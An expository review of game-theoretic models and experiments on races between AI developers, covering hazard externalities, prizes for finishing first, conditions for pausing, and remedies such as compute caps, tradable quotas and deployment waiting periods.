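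Gan's model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and each developer fixes its share for capability research at the start.

Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers choose, and better AI makes research faster. If half the computing power goes to capability research, the whole period takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three. Halving the research share to 25 percent lengthens the period only to about 22 months, because a slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage.

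The danger at any moment is the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur if none had happened yet. Gan writes it as

hazard = (h + k · speed of progress) · e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a system of a given capability, k is the danger of each further step to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows every month. In Gan's example, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

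Delay therefore lets developers reach each stage knowing more about safety, but it also exposes them for longer to the systems they already have. In Gan's example, if developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and even developers acting together would not slow down.

The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a chance of about 11 percent. Gan sets H at 1.39 for a race at full speed, which gives a 75 percent chance.

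### When a developer accepts one more month

A developer will choose to wait a month only if the delay makes the world sufficiently safer. Let V be the amount by which the cumulative hazard would fall if all N developers finished a month later. A developer that waits alone reduces the hazard by only V/N. All the developers benefit from that reduction, but each counts only its own benefit. The hazard externality is the part of the danger that a developer ignores because it falls on others.

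Waiting delays the developer's profits, which makes them worth less today. Gan discounts them at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. Waiting also makes the developer less likely to win the prize. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards an early finish. With κ at 0.075, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

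If the developers start level, a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is a fraction π of everything the industry stands to own, and Gan sets π at one half. The developers split the rest equally, whoever wins. The delay therefore reduces what a developer can expect to own by about 2.5 percent.

A developer waits only if its benefit is at least as large as both costs together:

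V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives Gan's hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule, which binds every developer at once, the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25 percent. Everyone finishes later by the same amount, so nobody's odds of winning change, and the developers count the whole reduction in danger.

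Suppose V is 6 percent. A developer that waits alone gains 2 percent from greater safety and loses 2.75 percent, so it does not wait. If all three wait, each gains 6 percent and loses only 0.25 percent.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan then calculates how fast the developers would go without the contest, without the hazard externality, or without either.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
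|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly pauses capability research, but the takeoff still ends in under six years because computing power keeps growing. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with racing.

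The contest's share of those 69 points depends on which factor we remove first. If we remove the contest first, the chance falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total drop. If we remove the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the total drop. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

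The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the safety benefit needs that benefit to be three times as large before it will wait. The contest raises the required benefit by 2.5 points for a developer that counts all of it, but by 7.5 points for one that counts a third. Removing either force first also removes much of the other's effect, so no single percentage measures the contest's share.

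### Where the numbers come from

The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the three companies are illustrative figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose them by judgment. Gan also inferred κ, the strength of the contest's reward for speed, from an assumption rather than measuring it. Gan assumed that racing developers would put half their computing power into capability research, then looked for the value of κ that would make this their best choice. This method attributes to the contest whatever part of the assumed speed the other forces cannot explain.

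If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead, delay removes less danger. At the assumed racing speed, a month's delay by everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by only 1.7 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality already account for 0.75 points of that hurdle, so a much weaker contest can explain the rest. A year's head start would multiply a developer's odds by only about 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the main example.

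The gap between racing and the common rule then shrinks to 21 points. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of that gap if it is done before removing the hazard externality and 20 percent if it is done after, for an average of 44 percent. By that average, the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of the gap than the prize does.

The method fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality would then push developers beyond the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median risk estimates, 5 to 10 percent, fall below this threshold. But the researchers were estimating the overall risk, while Gan's figure assumes a full-speed takeoff and so should be higher.

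The method also fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes a 50 percent research share the developers' best choice. If κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff lasts 12 months or less, they race at the maximum possible speed, putting 95 percent of their computing power into capability research.

The general result, that a shared danger and a prize for finishing early reinforce each other, is more reliable than the percentages. In Gan's main example, developers that faced only the danger or only the prize would go much more slowly, but the figures can't be used to predict how fast real companies would go under a common rule.

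### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

People often use "tragedy of the commons" for any situation in which everyone would gain from restraint but nobody restrains themselves, even if there is no shared stock to deplete. LaCroix and Mohseni, for example, model when AI researchers will follow ethics guidelines that nobody enforces. Their model has no stock that anyone depletes and no prize that anyone races for.

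Researchers in the model work in groups, and each decides whether to give up some resources to follow the guidelines. If enough members of a group do so, the group is safe. Otherwise, everyone in it may lose part of what they have. Suppose a group of ten needs five members to comply, complying takes 1 percent of a member's resources, and failure means an expected loss of 50 percent. If exactly four others comply, a researcher who gives up 1 percent avoids the much larger expected loss. In every other case, complying takes 1 percent without affecting whether the group is safe.

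In larger groups, one person's choice decides the outcome less often. LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation does best in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice, and when people believe the risk is high. People's decisions don't depend on the actual risk, so a group that underestimates the danger may fail to cooperate even when cooperation would be well worth it.

Three or four frontier developers would be a small group, but this model gives only limited reason to find that encouraging. In the model, no one loses first place by following the guidelines. A group that fails also harms only itself, and researchers elsewhere can copy the groups that did better, whereas developers could not learn from a worldwide catastrophe in that way.

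In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) tries to rank such problems with a Tragedy Index. The index grades five factors from low to extreme: the number and variety of the actors, the harm they do to one another, the temptation to defect when others do, the collective loss, and the obstacles to enforcement. The grades are worth 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 points, and the index is the geometric mean of the five scores.

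| | Actors | Harm to others | Temptation | Collective loss | Enforcement obstacles | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pasture | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 100 |
| Climate change | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Advanced AI | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |

Dasdan chose the grades personally and calls the tenfold steps somewhat arbitrary. If each step doubled the points instead, AI would score about 1.5 times as much as climate change rather than four times. A larger collective loss also raises the index, although Dasdan points out that having more to lose can make cooperation easier to sustain.

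A high score does not show that AI developers are depleting a commons either, because the index also covers arms races, bank runs and hockey players who refuse to wear helmets. Dasdan describes the private incentive to race in AI as "argued, not derived" and allows that the race may be a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

The effect of adding rivals is a better test of the comparison with fishing. In an open fishery, more owners mean more waste. In Gan's main example, two developers put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five developers, the research share reaches its ceiling of 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. In Polborn's model, however, the race is usually most reckless with just two rivals, and adding more makes it safer.

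The models differ on how adding a developer affects the danger. Gan's main example divides a given amount of danger among the developers, so each counts a smaller share as more join. In Polborn's model, each developer faces the full consequence of going further than anyone else has, and a small lead is less likely to decide a contest with many rivals. Gan also tries a version in which every developer adds its own fixed amount of danger. Each may then race less hard as more join, but the total danger still rises in every case from one developer to five. The comparison with an open fishery is therefore strongest if the dangers from separate developers add up.

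### Do developers bear enough of the risk themselves?

Matthew Barnett, replying to Sharpe in May 2025, denied that AI is a tragedy of the commons. He argued that a factory can dump its waste on the people downstream, but an AI system that destroyed the world would also kill the engineers and investors behind it. The benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical discoveries, would reach almost everyone, so each company's own interests should already include much of what matters to society. Barnett suggested that companies appear to race because they disagree about facts such as how quickly the risk rises with capability.

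Barnett relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. But a single planner has no rivals, so the model cannot show that rivalry is harmless. Gan accepts Barnett's central point, since a catastrophe at any company destroys everything the developers stand to own. The developers still race, because a company that waits alone gets only part of the possible safety benefit but suffers all the harm of falling behind.

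*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion. In its model, even the risk of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. The catastrophe would hurt every player equally, so a player faces the same risk whether it moves first or lets a rival do so, and the risk cancels out of the decision. This result depends on a rival being ready to take the same risk. If a developer's own restraint made the world noticeably safer, as it does in Gan's model, the risk would not cancel completely.

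Developers may race even if they care much more about survival than about winning. Suppose two developers each value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. They start with equal chances of winning and no risk of catastrophe, but either could make its own victory certain by slightly loosening its restrictions. Each would accept up to about 4.5 percentage points of extra catastrophe risk to do so. Once the other loosens its restrictions to match, their chances are equal again and both face more risk. Polborn shows that if the contest is decisive enough, developers end up with no restrictions, however little they value winning.

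Barnett's argument is stronger when the risk is low, because racing then adds much less risk in Gan's model. A company that believes the danger is tiny would hurry even without rivals, so fast development alone doesn't prove that the companies are trapped in a race.

Requests for a limit on everyone are better evidence. A company already moving at its preferred pace would have little reason to want a limit that slowed both itself and its rivals. The company heads who called for a slowdown in 2026 may also have had other motives, such as keeping out new competitors, but their requests fit Gan's account better than Barnett's.

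Even developers who share the danger fully may accept more of it than other people would. The founder of a winning company risks one life, like everyone else, but could gain far more money and power than almost anyone. Polborn recounts how Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind by setting the atmosphere on fire. Compton later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million. He would have died with everybody else, but hardly anyone outside the project had a say in that limit.

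Gan's common rule also leaves out the public, since it maximizes only what the developers stand to gain. The justified delay would be longer than 69 months if the rule counted everyone else's deaths, and shorter if it counted what customers and patients would gain from earlier progress.

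## When racers would rather stop: models and experiments

A halibut crew that won its race still had fish to sell, but the winner of an AI race may have nothing, because the winning system could cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone, including the winner. A developer that takes this danger seriously might prefer to stop if its rivals stopped too. This section covers several recent models of when that preference is strong enough to end a race, and two experiments that put people and language models in a simplified race.

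Most of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team in their model has some level of capability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety sets the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy all the value of the technology. Bova and colleagues, who build on this model, restate its main result that each team can rationally cut its own safety to win, even though this makes a disaster likely. But in the original model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Later models allow it to be worse, which gives racers a stronger reason to stop.

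### When racing is the best reply

A simple calculation, based on the one in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shows how much depends on the danger. Two countries each decide whether to race. Winning safely is worth W, losing to a safe winner is worth L, and a catastrophe is worth D to both. The chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe is q. If neither country races, both get 0. A country that races alone expects

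(1 − q) · W + q · D

Suppose W is 10, L is −10 and D is −90, so a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. Where only one races, the table lists the racing country's payoff first.

| | 5 percent danger | 20 percent danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One races, one holds back | 5, −14 | −10, −26 |
| Both race | −4.5, −4.5 | −18, −18 |

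If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent it is a stag hunt, so mutual restraint can last without enforcement as long as each country expects it of the other. The game changes at q = W/(W + |D|), where W is the value of winning and D is the value of a catastrophe. Above that threshold, which is 10 percent here, a country no longer gains by racing while the other holds back. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 percent.

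The loser's payoff doesn't affect that turning point, because nobody loses while both hold back, but it does affect how confident a country must be in its rival's restraint before holding back itself. At 20 percent danger, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. That threshold would rise to 71 percent if losing meant subjection, with a payoff of −50, and fall to 17 percent if the loser could expect a share of the benefits, with a payoff of 5.

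If the rival is racing, racing is the better reply in both columns. At 20 percent danger it yields −18, compared with −26 for holding back, because the country faces the same danger either way and racing gives it a chance of winning. But this assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If competition between two racers raised the danger to 30 percent, racing would yield −27, slightly worse than holding back. Much of the disagreement between the recent models comes from their assumptions about how one racer's restraint would affect the danger and the rival.

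### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of companies, this risk gives AGI a negative expected value even for the company that achieves it, yet all of them still race.

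In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a company that drops out of the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some company heads simultaneously warn of disaster, invest billions and ask for regulation. An industry-wide rule would free their companies from a race that they expect will leave them worse off, so supporting it need not be a sacrifice.

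Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer companies than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. In this model, more companies make the race riskier, whereas in Polborn's earlier model, races between two rivals were usually the most reckless.

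In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company's restraint can still help. If it convincingly commits itself to moving more slowly, its competitors respond by slowing down as well, and all of them can end up better off. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* leaves no room for such a response. It considers the moment at which one of two players could deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the player that waited gets a share S of its value. If not, both suffer a loss of D. The two players expect

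Leader: (1 − S) · πV − (1 − π) · D − I

Follower: S · πV − (1 − π) · D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines and cancels, so a player prefers to lead when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the player expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players there rush to deploy a system they expect to leave them worse off.

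Suppose the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, deployment costs 8, a catastrophe costs 400 and the loser gets nothing. The players rush to deploy as soon as AGI is worth 10, although deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 110. If a catastrophe cost 800, AGI would have to be worth more than 210 for deployment to have a positive expected value, but the players would still rush at 10. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

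Players have more reason to rush when they think their own system is safer than their rival's. If a player thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 75 percent, deploying first appears to save 5 percent of 400, or 20. That is more than the cost of 8, so this player would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and sees it in the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk.

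A large enough payoff for the loser, about 48 percent of the prize in the example, eliminates the suicide region. Tan also proposes making the leader alone liable for a disaster, since a cost that falls on only one player does not cancel out. Tan argues that this threat would deter a developer even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction, because the developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable.

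The cancellation depends on a rival ready to take the same risk immediately, even though Tan assumes that more research time makes a system safer. The model therefore describes the last moments of a race between players who no longer try to influence each other.

### A pause that both sides prefer

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider an earlier decision, in which two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. If the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of getting it first, cooperation becomes more stable, although both countries may still accelerate. Tan replies that this applies before a race begins, whereas a country already in one has to take its rival's acceleration as given.

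*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similar result for countries that are not level. Each either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. Racing gives a country an advantage in speed over a rival that pauses. If C is the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1, a country will pause alongside a pausing rival when

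C ≥ (W/0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · (1 − P) − 1

In this formula, W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, P is the country's chance of winning if both pause, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A similar formula gives the cost at which a country would pause even if its rival kept racing. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are as follows.

| | Level rivals | Frontrunner | Laggard |
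|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both pause | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Lowest C for pausing if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| Lowest C for pausing if the rival races | 8.9 | 2.9 | 14.8 |

Evenly matched rivals always race if C is below 1.6 and always pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, either outcome can last, so a pause depends on trust. Trust matters less when one country is clearly ahead. If C is above 3.1, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. If C is between 2.9 and 3.1, the frontrunner still pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it. Both race if C is below 2.9.

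Uncertainty makes restraint easier because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds for level rivals fall to 0.8 and 2.2. The result differs from Tan's because a country that pauses in this model may still win, and if it does, its system is safe. Its restraint therefore removes some of the danger even if its rival races.

The model makes a moratorium look easier than it would be, because when both countries pause, one of them still wins the prize, and does so safely. A government that expected a ban to put superintelligence out of reach for decades would need a stronger reason to accept it. The paper takes expert warnings, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. None of these shows how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat.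 Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### What rivals can see

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, each of two companies develops its technology at full speed until it decides to stop for good, and only further development creates danger.

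If each company can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the danger of the next step outweighs the profit from taking it alone. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and do the same.

Coordination becomes harder when news travels slowly and each company fears that the other may never stop. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a continuing race would last about a year on average before a catastrophe, if the model's unit of time is a year. Each company in the example sees only an 8.3 percent chance that the other would ever stop.

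| Average time to learn that a rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 30 months | Rational companies may stop at once or race until disaster |
| 12 months | Companies race until disaster |
| 6 months | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

Faster news of a rival's stop can make things worse before it makes them better. When the news takes 30 months to arrive, a company that keeps racing until it has confirmed the stop runs a large risk of disaster, so it may prefer to stop at the same time as its rival. At 12 months, the risk is small enough that both companies are tempted to wait for confirmation, and neither stops. At 6 months, a company can expect a rational rival to follow its stop soon enough to make stopping first worth the risk.

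*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down, pause and restart development. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the top speed of development. A catastrophe can happen only while the most advanced system is ahead of that knowledge, so the danger continues during a pause until the knowledge catches up.

The companies in this model care only about their own profits, which a catastrophe would end. If the danger is low, they race. If it is moderate, racing is stable, but so is keeping pace with safety knowledge. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Faster safety research also favors restraint, because keeping pace with it then means giving up less growth.

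Companies usually know more about their own unreleased systems than their rivals do, so a company that breaks an understanding can speed up in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. When the danger is moderate, the understanding lasts only if this hidden period is short enough. Suppose developing at full speed raises a company's profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 45 percent, the interest rate is 10 percent, and safety knowledge advances at half the top speed of development. The model then gives these limits on the hidden period.

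| Yearly rate of catastrophe when AI is ahead of safety | Longest hidden period that restraint can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any length |

Companies that see only a small danger would therefore need to reveal their internal progress quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden. Amodei has promised this kind of access at Anthropic.

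Earlier models gave less support for openness. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that countries take fewer risks when they learn they are far apart in the race, but more when they learn they are close. They also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

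The models disagree partly because they differ in how often the racers choose. In the earlier ones, each side sets its level of safety once, so information affects only how much risk it takes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each side keeps adjusting its speed, so information also lets it punish a rival that breaks an understanding. The newer model better fits frontier companies, which release several AI models a year and can respond to one another. If AI made research so fast that a hidden lead could settle the race before anyone reacted, the older models would fit better.

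### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival technology companies and analyzed the choices of 338 people. Each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

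In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both chose safe and 2 if they both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a winner who had chosen unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

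The table shows what players could expect if each made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe development yields a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice between always playing safe and never playing safe is a stag hunt, and a pair that always played safe would do much better than a pair that never did. Participants still often chose unsafe development at every level of risk.

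The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants were no more cautious at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, and the clearest was imitation. When two players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the participant's odds of choosing unsafe next by a factor of about 1.8.

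The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each participant's first choice. After a participant had played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction, with slightly more risk-taking at larger leads. The researchers found these patterns after seeing the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

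### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) had seven language models play the same game and added versions with three to five players. It first tested the models' understanding with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. The models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Doing the arithmetic for them or relabelling the two choices could change how they played, even though the game was the same.

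The models had no common strategy. Two models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond very differently to the level of risk, to an opponent's last move or to falling behind. Adding players did not consistently make them more or less reckless. Changing the labels could alter a model's choices, so the results are weak evidence of what a company or government would do in the same position. They also apply only to the model versions and instructions tested.

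### From small stakes to laboratories and states

The human experiment is better evidence, but it leaves out the shared catastrophe central to the theories. Only a winner who had cut corners could suffer a setback, and a player who came second kept all earlier earnings. In an AI race, the cautious loser might die along with the reckless winner. The experiment therefore can't show whether people ignore a shared danger, as Tan's model predicts, or hold back because of it. Participants also saw every move their opponent made, unlike AI developers.

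Higher stakes could change behavior in either direction. A government has far more to lose than someone playing for a small payment, both from a catastrophe and from coming second. It can also take months to decide, consult experts and negotiate with its rival, none of which the participants could do. But its leaders may answer to voters, generals or investors who punish them for falling behind.

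The finding about imitation is the most likely to apply outside the laboratory, because it did not depend on players being unusually willing to take risks and it matches economists' findings from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. If developers behave similarly, one company's visible shortcut could lead cautious rivals to take shortcuts too. An experiment would test the theories more closely if one player's setback could wipe out both players' earnings and if the loser's payoff without a setback varied.

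## Which remedies carry over to AI: limits, quotas, waiting periods and pooling

Players in the race experiment often copied an opponent's shortcut, although many pairs would have done better if a rule had stopped both from taking it. The remedies for fishing and oil were rules of this sort. Catch limits protected the fish even while boats kept racing, and guaranteed shares removed the reward for being first. The table lists what similar rules might do in AI.

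| Remedy | What it would limit | Reward for being first | Shared risk | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total limit | The industry's computing power for research | Unchanged | Lower, if developers can't get round it | An agreed division of the total |
| Individual quotas | Each developer's computing power for research | Unchanged, unless losers also get income | Lower, if the quotas are small | A share that keeps its value after a defeat |
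| Waiting period | How soon a new model can help build the next | Lower only if followers can skip the wait | Slightly lower | A way to detect secret use |
| Licensed entry | The number of developers | Unchanged for licence holders | Disputed | Power to exclude foreign developers |
| Joint project | The number of separate projects | Gone among members | Much lower, if no rival stays outside | A way to hold the operator to the deal |

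### Slowing everyone equally

A rule that delays everyone equally might avoid the problem of dividing the prize, because it need not change anyone's chance of coming first.

Even the weakest racer can gain from a common rule. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and gets nothing if it loses or if there is a catastrophe. In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent with racing and 6 percent under the rule. This developer can expect 2.5 from racing and about 8.3 under the rule, after discounting for the 51 months the rule adds. It is therefore better off under the rule even if nobody promises it part of the winner's gains. But a developer that put the risk of racing at only 5 percent would expect 9.5 from racing and at most 8.8 under the same rule, so it would refuse.

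Whether the odds stay the same depends on what "equal" means. Gan assumes that only the number of months between finishing dates matters, while in a Tullock contest proportions matter. The table shows the leader's chance of winning under each assumption if the leader would finish in 12 months and its one rival in 15.

| | Finishing months | If months of lead count | If proportions count |
|---|---|---|---|
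| No rule | 12 and 15 | 56% | 56% |
| Both finish 12 months later | 24 and 27 | 56% | 53% |
| Both work at half speed | 24 and 30 | 61% | 56% |

In this example, halving everyone's speed can help the leader, because it stretches a three-month lead to six, but adding the same number of months to everyone's schedule never does. The objection that equal slowing favours the leader therefore holds against a rule that limits everyone to the same fraction of full speed. A follower might want compensation for accepting such a rule, and the parties would again have to negotiate how to divide the prize.

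Even a rule that doesn't change the developers' odds of winning leaves the prize in place, so each developer could still gain by secretly breaking it. If three developers are level in Gan's example, a hidden head start of three months raises the cheater's chance of winning from 33 to 39 percent. If each month of lead counted for ten times as much, the same head start would raise it to 83 percent. Inspectors therefore have to be more thorough when a small lead matters more.

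### One company's restraint

A company that doesn't want to wait for a common rule could slow down by itself. Gan calculates what would happen if one of three developers cut its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the level the common rule would set. Its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement the common rule would bring. If one developer made a milder cut, to 10 percent, it would achieve 30 percent of the improvement from all three making that cut.

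If one of three developers holds back slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps no matter who wins. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. A voluntary pledge by all three to follow the common rule would not help either, because each would then gain by going faster than it had promised.

### A total limit

Computing power is the obvious thing to cap, since inspectors can count chips. But a limit on the whole industry's use would cause a race, as it did in the halibut fishery, unless it were divided among developers. If a government allowed a fixed total amount of computing power for research each year, first come, first served, each developer would try to use as much as it could early in the year.

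A workable cap would therefore have to apply to each developer separately. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking models that reach some level of capability without matching safety measures. Lifland thinks that deciding whether a model is safe enough involves judgments that the current science of risk assessment cannot settle. Computing power is easier to measure, but the same chips can train a model, test its safety or serve customers, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

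Developers would respond to a cap by putting more effort into whatever it left out, as navies did when they built cruisers instead of battleships. If a rule limited the share of computing power that went to research, a company could buy more chips. If it limited only the computing power used to train a model, developers could get better results by letting the model reason for longer when answering, as OpenAI did with o1. A cap on all computing power would still leave companies free to look for better algorithms, which AI systems increasingly help them find. A regulator could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but only if it knew about the improvements, which companies have good reason to keep secret.

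### Tradable quotas

A halibut quota gives its holder fish to sell however well other boats do, but a permit to use a certain amount of computing power gives an AI developer only a chance of winning the race. If a rival gains a decisive advantage first, the loser's unused permits may be worth nothing. A developer would therefore use its whole quota as early as the rules allowed and assign its best people to getting more out of each chip. Small quotas could still slow the race, but only by limiting how much computing power developers use, as any other cap would.

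Trading permits would also work differently in an AI race. When an efficient skipper buys quota from an inefficient one, both can gain, because the same fish then cost less to catch. When two companies are racing for a single prize, a trade that raises the buyer's chance of winning lowers the seller's by the same amount. They would have no reason to trade if they valued the prize equally and worked equally well. If they differed, permits would tend to go to the company that most wanted to win, which might not be the most careful one.

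A company that expects to lose does have one reason to sell its permits, since it gets the money before the race is over and doesn't have to rely on the winner's goodwill. But the sale makes the buyer faster, and a regulator worried about this might cap how much quota one company could hold, as the Alaskan council did.

Quotas would do more if they came with a share of the income. In Gan's main example, half of everything the industry stands to own goes to the winner alone. If that fell to a quarter, developers would put about 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, down from 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. Most of that benefit would come without direct limits on research. But the losers would have to believe that they will be paid, which is plausible for companies under one legal system and much less so for rival states.

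### A waiting period

Managers of the halibut fishery closed it for most of the year, and crews fished frantically whenever it opened. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period for AI, which is a different kind of closed season. According to the passage that Lifland quotes, a developer with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

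annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a similar rule might operate. A developer saves versions of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. For each one, it would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, and then do nothing with that version except test its safety until the wait was over. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early for a specific purpose, such as countering a harmful model already at large.

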